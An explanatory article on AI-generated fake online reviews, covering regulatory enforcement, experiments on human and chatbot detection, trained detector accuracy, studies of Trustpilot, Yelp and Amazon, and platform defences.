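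The FTC alleges that the company used the invented praise to dilute one-star reviews from real customers. A business with ten one-star reviews needs 35 five-star reviews to raise its average to 4.1, so a cheap source of text is useful for this kind of fraud. The lawsuit seeks civil penalties under the review rule, but the authorities still have to prove their allegations.

### Enforcement against hidden reviews

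A business can also distort its rating by hiding genuine criticism, even if the reviews that remain are all honest. The US rule prohibits businesses from using groundless legal threats, physical threats or intimidation to prevent or remove a negative review. If a business has hidden reviews for being negative, it also may not present the reviews on its own site as most or all of those it received. It may remove reviews for other reasons, such as abusive language or a reasonable belief that they are fake, if it applies the same standard to positive and negative reviews.

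The best-known US case of this kind predates the rule. In 2022, the clothing retailer Fashion Nova agreed to pay $4.2 million to settle FTC allegations that it had kept reviews with fewer than four stars off its website. A fake-review detector would not have uncovered this, because the missing reviews were genuine and the published ones could have been too.

### Commitments from platforms in the UK

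In January 2025, Google agreed with the UK's CMA to strengthen its measures against fake reviews and to act against the businesses and reviewers responsible. Amazon made similar commitments in June. It also agreed to tackle sellers who attach one product's good reviews to another, which can mislead shoppers even if every review is genuine. Both agreements ended investigations that the CMA had opened under older law, before it gained the power to impose fines itself.

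## Whether people and chatbots can spot generated reviews

Neither shoppers nor chatbots seem able to identify generated reviews from the text alone, and laws against fake reviews have little effect if nobody can identify them. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, showed 50 product reviews, half of them generated, to 288 people and seven language models. The people were right 50.8% of the time, and none of the models did better. The researchers conclude that neither humans nor machines can tell generated reviews from real ones. The results support that conclusion for people but not for machines in general, because the seven models had not been trained for the task, and trained detectors usually do much better.

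### The test

The researchers selected the 25 human-written reviews at random from Amazon's home and kitchen category. OpenAI's o1 generated the other 25 from information about real products. The researchers had measured the style of several thousand real Amazon reviews and designed their prompts to imitate it, so the test represents a careful attacker rather than someone who types a product name into a chatbot.

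The researchers compared the two sets on 13 features, such as length and star rating, and found no significant difference. But with only 25 reviews in each set, the comparison could have missed large differences. The generated reviews averaged 66 words and the human ones 36, mainly because a few generated reviews were very long.

Meng and colleagues recruited 300 UK adults, matched to the population in age, sex and ethnicity, and excluded 12 with incomplete data. Participants imagined that they worked in Amazon's quality assurance department. They saw each review next to the product's details, decided whether a person or an AI had written it, and rated their confidence. They received no feedback.

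### How people did

Participants correctly labelled 65.8% of the human reviews but only 35.8% of the generated ones. The gap arose because they answered "real" about 65% of the time, whichever kind of review they saw, not because they were better at recognising human writing. Someone who ignored the text and answered "real" at random 65% of the time would get 65% of the human reviews and 35% of the generated ones right. Participants beat this guesser by 0.8 percentage points, which is within the margin of error of about 0.9 points.

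The results showed little sign that any participants were especially good at spotting generated reviews. Scores had a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and guessing on 50 reviews would produce about 7. Participants' average confidence was 67%, but confident participants were no more accurate than hesitant ones. Gender, education and familiarity with language models made no measurable difference. Younger people did slightly better, but age explained only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy rose slightly during the test and levelled off at around 51.5%.

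Other experiments, including earlier ones with GPT-2's reviews, had similar results. Kovács (2024), in *The Turing test of online reviews*, found that people could not recognise GPT-4's reviews even when they were paid for accuracy. In *Genuine or Fake?*, 151 consumers judged six reviews each and were right 53.2% of the time, just within the range expected from guessing. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found the same for news articles from six models. The smallest model had seven billion parameters, about as many as GPT-J-6B.

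Practice may help some people, though few shoppers have the relevant expertise. Participants in the news experiment who said they had such expertise were more accurate. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) also cites research in which people who often used ChatGPT for writing were good at recognising AI text. Meng and colleagues asked only how familiar participants were with language models, which may not measure the same skill, and a 36-word review gives even an expert few clues.

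### How the chatbots did

The seven models judged the same 50 reviews three times, also with the product details. The table gives each judge's recall and precision. Recall is the share of reviews of one kind that the judge labelled correctly, and precision is the share of its labels of one kind that were correct.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision, human reviews | Recall, human reviews | Precision, generated reviews | Recall, generated reviews |
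|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50.8% | 50.6% | 65.8% | 51.2% | 35.8% |
| o1 | 50.7% | 50.3% | 100% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Grok-3 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% | none labelled | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | 49.6% | 89.3% | 46.7% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 47.3% | 48.5% | 86.7% | 37.5% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 46.7% | 48.1% | 84.0% | 36.8% | 9.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 46.2% | 80.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
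| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.7% | 35.8% | 38.7% | 33.3% | 30.7% |

Each model's accuracy here is the average of its two recall figures and covers all 150 of its answers. Meng and colleagues report slightly different values for most models, perhaps because they counted the majority verdict on each review. Their 35.6% accuracy for Gemma-3 is inconsistent with their own recall figures.

o1's perfect precision on generated reviews comes from a single answer. It called 149 of the 150 reviews real and happened to be right about the other one. It had written the generated reviews itself, so a model does not necessarily recognise its own work. Grok-3 called every review real.

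Meng and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1's accuracy at 38%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing but may be due to chance. Its three rounds covered the same 50 reviews, so they provide much less evidence than 150 separate reviews would. Random guessing on 50 reviews would get 19 or fewer right (38%) about 6% of the time, so one such score among the seven models tested is not surprising.

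The models were also more confident than the people, with an average confidence of 86%. A site that asked a chatbot to check its reviews would therefore get confident answers that were no more reliable than guesses.

### Distrust of praise and trust in length

People were more suspicious of favourable reviews. As star ratings rose, fewer participants recognised human reviews as human (a correlation of −0.72) and more recognised generated reviews as generated (0.75). Both results fit what Meng and colleagues call a "scepticism bias", a tendency to suspect praise and believe complaints. The correlations cannot show whether participants reacted to the rating or to the enthusiastic wording that tends to go with it.

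Being suspicious of praise makes some sense, since most fake reviews on real sites are favourable. It was little use in this test because the generated reviews had slightly lower ratings than the human ones, averaging 3.9 stars against 4.4. It might work better on a site where sellers buy five-star reviews, but it would still hurt honest businesses with enthusiastic customers. It also would not protect a business like the sole trader whose rating collapsed after 11 malicious reviews. A platform that relied on readers' reports would probably receive too many about honest praise and too few about fake complaints.

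Six of the seven models had a different bias and called most reviews real. Meng and colleagues suggest that the models favoured this answer because people wrote most of the text in their training data. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, and they acknowledge that different prompts might have changed the results. For example, telling the models that half the reviews were generated might have led them to label more reviews as generated.

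Together, the models labelled 17% of the human reviews as generated but only 9% of the generated ones. A preference for "real" can't fully explain their errors, because a judge who guessed with that preference would flag both kinds equally often.

Length may account for some of the difference. The models' accuracy rose with word count on human reviews (a correlation of 0.85) and fell with it on generated ones (−0.47). They seem to have used length and detail as signs of a human author, but a language model can produce a long review as easily as a short one.

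### What 50 reviews can show

The number of participants makes the experiment look more precise than it is, because adding people improves the estimate of how well people judge these 50 reviews, but not of how well they judge reviews in general. If the share of participants who were right varied between reviews with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over 50 reviews would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Accuracy on similar reviews could then plausibly be between 45% and 56%. That range still rules out much skill at spotting generated reviews, but only for home and kitchen products and one model with one set of prompts.

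Some of the 25 human reviews may have been fake. Alma Economics' estimate that 11% to 15% of reviews are fake covers this category, and at that rate about three of the 25 would be. This matters because the researchers asked participants to imagine flagging "suspicious fake reviews" but scored them on whether they could tell human writing from AI writing. A participant who correctly flagged a human-written review that a seller had paid for would have lost a point.

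Shoppers on a real site can also compare a review with others of the same product, see whether it is verified, and look at what else the reviewer has posted. Platforms can examine accounts and the networks between them. The experiment shows that people are poor at judging a single review from its text alone, but they may do better with this other information.

### Why training makes a difference

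A judge that scores 50% has failed to tell two sets of texts apart, but another judge may still succeed. Chatbots learn mostly from text with no label saying whether a person or a program wrote it. A detector trained on thousands of labelled examples can learn clues too slight for a reader to notice, such as a small difference in how often a common phrase appears.

A detector can combine many weak clues into a strong one. If each clue points to the right answer 60% of the time and the clues are independent, a detector that follows the majority is right about 83% of the time with 21 clues and about 98% of the time with 101. The gain is smaller in practice because real clues overlap. Short reviews are harder to classify because they contain fewer clues.

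Training also matters because the same clue can suggest a generated review in one collection and a human review in another. In the Amazon reviews that Jabarian and Imas tested, distinct words made up 79% of the average human review and 85% to 89% of the average generated one. Agrahari and colleagues found the reverse in their own collection, where the generated reviews repeated words more. Advice to look for repetitive writing would therefore help shoppers with one collection and fail on the other. A detector can learn which pattern holds on a particular site.

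### Trained detectors on recent reviews

Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and a RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2's output. They used 200 Amazon reviews and 100 restaurant reviews that people wrote before 2020, along with versions of them generated by four models released in 2025. The ranges in the table cover the four models.

| Detector | Human Amazon reviews flagged | Generated Amazon reviews missed | Human restaurant reviews flagged | Generated restaurant reviews missed |
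|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0–0.5% | 0.8% | 0–2% |
| OriginalityAI | 1.7% | 0–1.6% | 2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5–5% | 1.0% | 2–7% |
| RoBERTa (GPT-2) | 30.6% | 25.5–51% | 51.8% | 17–33% |

The commercial detectors made far fewer errors than the people and chatbots in Meng and colleagues' test. The comparison is not exact, because Jabarian and Imas asked the models to reproduce the content of each review rather than imitate the measured style of real reviews. Their human texts also came from well-known public collections, which the detectors' makers may have used for training. But these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the detectors' error rates of a few per cent and guessing. The old RoBERTa detector did badly on the same texts, so training helps only if it is reasonably up to date.

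A platform should expect somewhat higher error rates than those in the table, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and type of text using the same texts they then scored. On Pangram's scale from 0 to 1, the best threshold was 0.0077 for Amazon reviews, 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1 for extracts from novels. A site that used 0.5 for everything would probably miss more of the generated reviews.

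Detectors produce more false positives on short reviews. On texts of fewer than 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the human Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the human restaurant reviews, and OriginalityAI did not score some texts. Reviews this short are normal, since the Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues analysed averaged 30 words.

### Reviews from models the detector has not seen

Platforms also have to detect reviews from models released after they trained their detector. *A General Method for Detecting Information Generated by Large Language Models* describes a detector for this situation. Its training data were 20,000 texts written by people and five models, covering five types of text, including Yelp reviews. The models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger relative of GPT-J-6B.

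The detector turns each text into a vector and compares it with stored vectors that represent the known authors and types of text. Training then minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

Total = *a* × classification errors + *b* × gap between human texts + *c* × gap between generated texts

The second penalty is the largest difference between the vectors of human texts of any two types, such as reviews and news. The third is the largest such difference between generated texts from any two combinations of model and type. Together they push the detector towards features that all five models share, which a sixth model is more likely to share too.

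The researchers left out one model and one type of text at a time, trained the detector on the rest, and tested it on the missing combination. Over all 25 combinations, its average AUROC was 0.888, compared with 0.840 for the best of eight other detectors. Its special design explains only part of this lead, since the detector still scored 0.861 without the stored vectors and 0.858 without the two gap penalties.

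They then trained it on all 20,000 texts and tested it on 1,000 new Yelp reviews and 1,000 reviews by Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose output was not in the training data. It did better than the three detectors they compared it with. This was an easier test than the 25 combinations because the training data already included Yelp reviews. Gemini also continued the first 30 words of real reviews, whereas an attacker would more likely ask for a complete review of a particular business. Even so, the results show that a detector can recognise generated text from an unfamiliar model.

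Tests from 2026 used newer models. The RoBERTa detector in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace* did well on three unfamiliar models (Grok 4, Qwen3 and Phi-4) when the prompts were familiar. It also did well on short reviews, with an F1 score of 99.4% on Google reviews of 20 to 100 words (99.9% on longer ones) and 99.6% on short reviews of health apps, a subject absent from its training data.

Other detectors' performance drops more when the model changes. *Sem-Detect* (2026) tested a detector of AI-written academic peer reviews, which caught 91% of them when the models were familiar, 67% when the models were new, and 65% when the prompts were new as well. Its precision stayed above 90%, so the new models led to more missed AI reviews but not more false accusations. If the same happened on a review site, the site would flag fewer reviews and might wrongly conclude that fewer were being generated.

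The way an attacker uses a model can matter as much as the choice of model. In June 2026, Epoch AI tested current versions of the same three commercial detectors on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The detectors missed at most 1% of the texts produced by a simple request, but 10% to 18% of those that imitated a particular author's style. The passages were about 500 words long and none were reviews. Detectors would probably miss a larger share of careful imitations on a review site, where most texts are much shorter.

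## Evidence of AI-written reviews on Trustpilot and Yelp

AI-written reviews appear on live platforms, but it is much harder to establish who posts them and why. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) looked for changes in Trustpilot's ratings just after OpenAI cut its prices or released new models. Unverified reviews became slightly more negative, and the researchers suggest that firms were using AI to attack their rivals. The ratings seem to have shifted after model releases, but the evidence for attacks is weak. The best available estimate of how common AI-written reviews are comes from Amazon, where they made up about 3% of prominent reviews in 2025.

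### Comparing verified and unverified reviews

The Trustpilot data contain 13.8 million reviews of 136,750 companies from 2023 and 2024. Lerman and colleagues identified ten dates in those years on which OpenAI cut a price, released a cheaper or more efficient model, or did both. They compared the seven days before each date with the seven days after, excluding the date itself. These periods contain 2.8 million reviews, about 40% of them unverified.

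A simple before-and-after comparison could mislead, because ratings might fall for an unrelated reason such as late deliveries. The researchers therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. Their comparison group was verified reviews, which are harder to fake in bulk:

Effect = (unverified after − unverified before) − (verified after − verified before)

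Subtracting the change in verified ratings from the change in unverified ratings removes the effect of late deliveries if they lower both kinds of rating equally. The average verified rating rose by 0.0045 stars, which is within the margin of error, and the average unverified rating fell by 0.0126. The estimated effect is therefore −0.0126 − 0.0045 = −0.0171 stars. These figures account for lasting differences between companies and for the calendar week.

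The design assumes that verified and unverified ratings would have changed by the same amount if OpenAI had done nothing. Nobody can test that directly, but the researchers checked whether the gap between the two was already changing in the seven days before each event. They found no sign of this for the average rating or the shares of one-star and five-star reviews.

### The size of the change

Across all ten events, the one-star share of unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified reviews, and the five-star share fell by 0.46 points. The change came mainly from dates when OpenAI only released a model.

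| Type of event | Events | Average rating (stars) | One-star share (points) | Five-star share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | −0.017 | +0.34 | −0.46 |
| Model release only | 4 | −0.032 | +0.70 | −0.86 |
| Price cut only | 4 | −0.005 | −0.02 | −0.16 |
| Both | 2 | −0.011 | +0.20 | −0.34 |

The estimates in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero. Even the clearer effects are modest. Trustpilot received about 56,000 unverified reviews in a typical week of the study, so 0.34 percentage points is roughly 190 reviews across the whole site. The average rating fell furthest three to five days after an event and then recovered.

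Lerman and colleagues conclude that the people producing AI-written reviews respond to better models rather than lower prices. The effects of quality and price are hard to separate because new models were often cheaper too. GPT-4o's output cost half as much as GPT-4 Turbo's, and GPT-4o mini's cost 60% less than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The "price cut" of 1 March 2023 came on the same day that OpenAI first offered developers the model behind ChatGPT, and unverified ratings fell after that date too.

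The results for individual releases fit the explanation less well. GPT-4o mini was the cheapest text generator on the list and the obvious choice for bulk reviews, yet after its release the average rating fell by only 0.012 stars and the share of one-star reviews did not rise. The rating fell three times as much after the release of o1-mini, whose output was 20 times as expensive. It fell by the same amount after the release of a "realtime" model designed for live conversation, although that result could be due to chance.

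The study has millions of reviews but only ten dates, so an unrelated event in one of those weeks could affect the results. For example, GPT-4o mini came out on 18 July 2024, the day before a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers worldwide and grounded flights. Comparing with verified reviews removes such an effect only if stranded travellers post verified and unverified reviews in the usual proportions. Repeating the analysis on many randomly chosen dates would show how often ratings shift this much without news from OpenAI, but the researchers report no such test.

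### Which companies the change affected

The researchers also divided companies with at least 50 reviews into four equal groups by number of reviews. The average rating fell by 0.035 stars in the group with the fewest reviews (50 to 80 over two years) and by 0.022 in the group with the most (at least 431). The two middle groups showed no clear change.

Lerman and colleagues suggest that these companies are the most attractive targets, because a few bad reviews can badly damage a company that has few reviews, and taking even a small share of a large company's customers may be worth the effort. However, the share of one-star reviews did not clearly rise in any of the four groups. The clearer change was a fall in the five-star share, which would not be the main effect of an attack with one-star reviews. The estimate for the smallest companies is also too imprecise to distinguish from the estimate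 for the next group up.

### Bursts of reviews

A supplier who posts many fake reviews at once might cause a burst of reviews. Lerman and colleagues therefore counted the days on which a company received 20 to 99 reviews of the same kind, verified or unverified. After model releases, such days became more common for unverified reviews relative to verified ones, by 0.011 percentage points, or about 200 extra days across all companies and all four releases. The researchers interpret these bursts as batches of AI-written reviews that got past Trustpilot's filter.

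The same estimates imply that these busy days became rarer for both kinds of review, falling by 0.030 points for verified reviews and 0.019 for unverified ones. The apparent surge for unverified reviews is therefore a smaller decline than the one for verified reviews.

Much of the result also depends on one release, the realtime model of 18 December 2024, which had by far the largest effect. The average increase over the four releases is 0.010 points, but only 0.003 without it. Before the other three releases, the gap between verified and unverified reviews was already changing, so the researchers cannot attribute the changes that followed them to OpenAI.

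The seven days after that release were 19 to 25 December. Many companies ask customers for a verified review after an order, and they may send fewer requests over Christmas. Verified reviews would then have fewer busy days, and unverified reviews would appear to surge by comparison even if nobody had posted fakes.

### Whether firms attacked their rivals

Lerman and colleagues give three reasons why a firm might use AI to attack a competitor rather than to praise itself. Fake praise points to the company that benefits, bad reviews tend to influence customers more than good ones, and a detailed complaint may be harder to invent than general praise, so it may require a better model. Attacks do happen, and Which? interviewed a sole trader who had been targeted. These reasons explain why a firm might attack a competitor, but the Trustpilot data do not identify who wrote any review. The researchers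 call part of this interpretation suggestive.

The share of one-star reviews can rise without any increase in their number. Suppose a site has 1,000 unverified reviews, 380 with one star and 530 with five.

| Change | One-star share | Five-star share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 53.0% |
| Attackers add six one-star reviews | 38.4% | 52.7% |
| Nine five-star reviews disappear | 38.3% | 52.6% |

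An attack with one-star reviews and a disappearance of praise have almost the same effect, and both are close to what the researchers found. Review counts should show which one happened. The number of unverified one-star reviews did not rise relative to verified ones and appears to have fallen slightly. This is only weak evidence against an attack, because the gap between these counts was already changing before the events.

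Trustpilot may have caused the shift by removing more five-star reviews. The researchers' data include only reviews that remained after moderation, and Trustpilot removed about 6% of submissions as fake in those years. A temporary rise to 7% would be enough to explain the shift if all the extra removals were five-star reviews. The rate can change considerably. NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) puts the fake share at more than 10% for 2025.

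Lerman and colleagues consider this possibility less likely. They argue that platforms usually react more slowly than fraudsters, and that a general change in moderation would not mainly affect the smallest and largest companies or coincide with short bursts of reviews. These are good arguments against the idea that Trustpilot changed its policy within days of each release, but they are less convincing against an automatic filter that reacts to a wave of AI-written praise. Such a filter would affect the companies receiving the praise, though it would also have to remove some older or genuine five-star reviews to push the share of five-star reviews below its previous level.

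They also describe their results as a lower bound on AI activity, because Trustpilot had already removed some fake reviews and the method detects only short-term responses to OpenAI's announcements. The results are a lower bound only if AI caused the shift.

### No direct evidence of AI text

The researchers tested two indirect signs of AI writing, length and similarity, but did not identify any individual review as AI-written. To measure similarity, they converted reviews into vectors and calculated how close each was to the average for its company in the same week. They expected AI-written reviews to resemble each other more, but neither similarity nor length changed measurably.

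These tests could easily have missed a small number of AI-written reviews. If AI wrote 0.5% of unverified reviews after a release, and each was 40 words longer than usual, the average length would rise by only 0.2 words, well within the margin of error. A more direct check would run a modern detector on reviews from before and after each release and compare the flagged shares. The detector's errors would matter less because they would affect both periods about equally.

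### Honest customers who use AI

An increase in AI-written reviews would not necessarily mean more fake ones, since honest customers use chatbots too. Lerman and colleagues assume that verified reviewers seldom generate text through OpenAI's API. This is probably true, but most people use ChatGPT instead. OpenAI gave free ChatGPT users access to GPT-4o at launch and to GPT-4o mini later. API price cuts did not affect these users, so if customers used the improved chatbot to write complaints, ratings might shift after model releases but not after price cuts, as they did on Trustpilot. This explanation does not fit every release, because the realtime model was for developers.

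Better evidence that ordinary customers use chatbots comes from Italy, where a ban made ChatGPT unavailable for about four weeks in 2023. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, Gu and Spann (2025) compared TripAdvisor reviews of Italian hotels with reviews of German and French hotels. They found that access to ChatGPT increased the number of reviews written on desktop devices.

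Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Hotel reviews changed when ChatGPT became available, study of Italian ban finds* that the published version of the study covers 1,930 hotels in Italy and 2,979 in Germany, France, Spain and Greece. With ChatGPT available, reviews were also longer, more subjective and more extreme in sentiment. Gu and Spann attribute this to AI reducing the effort of writing a review. If they are right, reviews can become more extreme without anyone inventing a stay, and a site that treated such a change as a sign of fraud would suspect honest guests. But the study did not identify which reviews involved AI, and different travel patterns in the comparison countries could explain part of the result.

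### What the text costs

Generating text is already so cheap that further price cuts should hardly matter to a fraudster. The average Trustpilot review in the study has 33 words, or about 45 tokens. Generating 14,000 such reviews, as many as in the GPT-J-6B study, would take about 630,000 tokens. At GPT-4o mini's 2024 price of $0.0006 per 1,000 output tokens, that would cost about 38 cents.

| Model | Output price per 1,000 tokens | Cost of 14,000 reviews |
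|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci, 2022 | $0.0200 | $12.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | $0.0020 | $1.26 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | $0.0150 | $9.45 |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | $0.0006 | $0.38 |

The provider also charges for prompts, so at 300 tokens per prompt, the GPT-4o mini total would rise to about $1. Someone who already owned a suitable computer could run GPT-J-6B for little more than the cost of electricity.

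Even at Singapore's low prices of S$1 to S$2, one posted review costs more than generating all 14,000 texts, which took 38 cents. The writing therefore accounts for almost none of the price a buyer pays.

These costs help explain why price cuts had no measurable effect on Trustpilot, but they also make it less obvious why a new model should have had an effect. Fluent text was already almost free in 2022, so a 2024 release could change a fraudster's behaviour only if it made reviews noticeably more convincing or easier to produce.

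### The Yelp study

The first attempt to count AI-written reviews on a live platform dates from 2023, when Gambetti and Han applied their GPT-Neo detector to 131,266 Yelp reviews of New York restaurants. The reviews were posted from 2021 onwards, after GPT-3 became available, and all had passed Yelp's own filter. The detector flagged 8.48% of them, but only 0.10%, or about 130 reviews, with at least 99% confidence.

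The 8.48% includes false positives. In the researchers' test, which used equal numbers of real and generated reviews, the detector caught 95.2% of the generated ones, and 95.8% of the reviews it flagged were generated. Out of 1,000 reviews of each kind, it would therefore correctly flag 952 and wrongly flag about 42, a false positive rate of 4.2%. A standard correction is

True share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

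which gives (8.48 − 4.2) / (95.2 − 4.2), or about 4.7%.

Even 4.7% is probably too high. Gambetti and Han trained and tested the detector on reviews by "elite" users, whom Yelp vets and whose reviews average about 140 words. The ordinary reviews that it flagged were much shorter (about 195 characters, based on the reported reading times) and used simpler words. The detector may have mistaken short, plain reviews for generated ones. If its false positive rate on ordinary reviews was 8.5%, the true share could be zero.

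The researchers could have measured the false positive rate directly using their reviews from before GPT-3 became available, because any flag on those would almost certainly have been wrong. They excluded these reviews from the analysis.

The flagged reviews averaged 4.37 stars, compared with 3.94 for the others, and came from users who had posted fewer reviews. They were also slightly more common at restaurants with fewer visitors. These patterns are equally consistent with struggling restaurants buying praise and with the detector wrongly flagging short, happy reviews from casual customers.

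### How common AI-written reviews are on Amazon

*Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025), from the company behind the detector Pangram, gives a more recent estimate. Pangram checked 30,000 reviews that Amazon displayed prominently for 500 best-selling products and labelled 909 of them, or 3%, as AI-written with high confidence.

The company has an interest in finding AI text, but Jabarian and Imas measured its detector's error rates independently. Correcting for their error rates on Amazon reviews (0.5% false positives and at most 0.5% missed) lowers the estimate from 3% to about 2.6%. Using their 1.9% false positive rate for reviews under 50 words lowers it to about 1.2%. The true figure is probably closer to 2.6%, because many of the reviews would have been longer than 50 words and the company counted only high-confidence results. The share could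 be quite different for less popular products.

The AI-written reviews on Amazon were mostly favourable, unlike the suspected ones on Trustpilot. Of the reviews Pangram flagged, 74% gave five stars and 10% gave one star, compared with 59% and 22% of the human ones. This pattern could come from sellers buying positive reviews or from satisfied customers asking a chatbot for help. Spero acknowledges that some of the reviewers may have meant well, but still describes AI-written reviews as illegal. US law prohibits them only if they are false.

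About 93% of the AI-written reviews on Amazon were verified purchases. Spero does not give the share of human reviews that were verified, so it is unclear whether AI text is less common among verified reviews there. The figure still shows that verified reviews can include AI text, so those on Trustpilot may too. However, Trustpilot verifies reviews differently, and its verified ratings barely changed after OpenAI's announcements.

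The Amazon estimate is from July 2025 and may already be too low. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text by August 2026, after correcting for their detectors' errors. The share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before. Their sample excludes pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and most reviews are shorter than that, so the figure cannot be applied to review sites.

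## How review platforms defend themselves

Review sites combine several defences, because each catches fakes that the others miss. They search the text for signs of machine writing or copying, check purchases, look for suspicious accounts and groups, and have staff investigate difficult cases. Trustpilot removed 7.8 million reviews as fake in 2025, more than one in ten of those it received, but that total does not show how many fakes stayed up or how many honest reviews were removed. Accounts and their connections are probably better evidence than text, since a language model can imitate a customer's writing but cannot supply a purchase or an account history. All these defences wrongly flag some honest reviews, and where fakes are rare, these can outnumber the fakes caught.

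### Trustpilot's removals

Trustpilot published its latest transparency report in November 2026. According to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026), the 7.8 million removals were 11% of the year's submissions, which NewsIreland.EU puts at 70 million. The 2024 figures below come from TechInformed and Trustpilot's announcement of its previous report.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
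|---|---|---|
| Reviews received | 61 million | 70 million |
| Removed as fake | 4.5 million | 7.8 million |
| Share removed | 7% | 11% |
| Removed automatically | 4.1 million (90%) | 7.1 million (91%) |
| Removed in other ways | 0.45 million | 0.7 million |

Trustpilot removed about 6% of the reviews submitted in 2023 and 2024, the period that Lerman and colleagues studied. In 2025, removals rose by 73%, while submissions rose by only 15%. At the 2024 rate, Trustpilot would have removed about 5.2 million reviews that year, which is 2.6 million fewer than it did.

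Software made most of the extra removals. TechInformed reports that automatic removals rose by 53% in 2024, which implies about 2.6 million in 2023. In 2025 there were 7.1 million. Trustpilot warns that "bad actors" are using AI to deceive people on a larger scale, but a year earlier it had attributed the rise in automatic removals to improvements in its software. More fakes and better detection would both raise the count, and it is impossible to tell from the totals how much each contributed.

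Trustpilot puts warnings on the profiles of businesses that persistently break its rules. It recorded 10,338 active warnings in 2025, 20% more than the year before. Yelp and Tripadvisor use similar alerts.

### What removal counts leave out

A removal count does not include the fakes a platform missed. Suppose all 7.8 million reviews Trustpilot removed were fake. If it caught 90% of the fakes, it received 8.7 million of them, or 12% of submissions. If it caught only half, it received 15.6 million, or 22%, and 7.8 million stayed on the site.

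Test purchases of fake reviews give some idea of what gets past the platforms' checks. Google told Which? that its automated systems scan every review before publication and that trained analysts also check content. Which? was still able to list an invented business on Google and publish the reviews it had bought. Bought reviews also appeared on Trustpilot, though more slowly. A regulator could estimate the share each platform misses by repeating this test with several hundred reviews.

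Trustpilot's count also doesn't show how many removals were mistakes. If one in ten was wrong, 780,000 honest reviews were removed in a year. The count doesn't separate AI-written fakes from human-written ones either. Comparing totals across Amazon, Google and Trustpilot would not help much, because each company decides for itself what counts as fake and whether a review blocked before publication counts as a removal.

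Business Quarter reports that Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million in March 2026 over whether its reviews were authentic and representative. Trustpilot disputes the findings and plans to appeal.

### Text detectors and near-duplicate search

Trustpilot told the consumer organisation Which? that it runs every submitted review through generative AI before publication (*How recovery scammers target recent scam victims on Trustpilot*). Software that analyses the text is cheap, works on an account's first review, and can block a fake before anyone sees it. But detecting AI writing does not show whether the reviewer had the experience described.

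Near-duplicate search looks for other reviews that resemble the one in question. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JARVIS*, describe such a search at the Chinese online retailer JD.com. The system gives each pair of reviews a similarity score:

Similarity = 0.5 × closeness in meaning + 0.5 × overlap in wording

The system measures closeness in meaning by converting each review and its photographs into a vector and comparing the vectors. Two reviews that make the same points in different words might score 0.9 for meaning and 0.1 for wording, while two that share a promotional phrase but otherwise differ might score 0.4 and 0.6. Both pairs get a combined score of 0.5, so the search can find either kind of resemblance. The 25 most similar reviews then go to the next stage. When the researchers removed the comparison of meaning, the system caught fewer fakes and wrongly flagged more genuine reviews.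 Removing the comparison of wording mainly reduced the number of fakes it caught.

Searching for similar reviews catches templates and copied text more easily than newly generated text. Similar reviews are stronger evidence of fakery if the accounts also behave alike. In the recovery scam case, fraudsters offered to get back money that people had lost in earlier scams, and Trustpilot blocked accounts that had left many similar reviews on similar companies' profiles.

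### Purchase verification

A platform that handles the sale, as Amazon does, can check whether a reviewer's account bought the product. This stops people who never placed an order and makes fraud much more expensive. Generating 14,000 short reviews cost about 38 cents at 2024 prices. If each review also required a real purchase that cost the seller $10 in product, delivery and Amazon's fee, the 14,000 reviews would cost $140,000.

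Verifying a purchase does not show that the review is sincere, so a five-star review written in return for a refund can still pass. Verified reviews can also be unrepresentative, because a business that chooses whom to invite can ask only its satisfied customers.

Many honest customers cannot verify their experience. Someone who paid cash at a café has no order number, and neither does someone who received headphones as a gift or stayed in a room that a friend had booked. A patient reviewing a clinic may have a receipt but not want to share it. About 40% of the Trustpilot reviews in Lerman and colleagues' comparison were unverified, so hiding all such reviews would remove many honest ones along with the fakes. A platform can instead label verified reviews and give them more weight in the average, which reduces the influence of fakes without hiding anyone's review.

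### Accounts, timing and groups

A fraudster who can generate unlimited text still needs accounts to post it. Platforms can see when each account posts, which businesses it reviews and which other accounts use the same device or internet connection. They can use these records to catch operations that reuse accounts or post many reviews at once. The FTC relied partly on such patterns in its case against Premium Home Service.

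Unlike the metadata detector in the GPT-J-6B study, this approach doesn't require anyone's education or job history. However, suspicious patterns can have innocent explanations. A restaurant may get fifty reviews in a day after appearing on television, and a family or student residence may share one internet connection. New accounts also have little history to examine.

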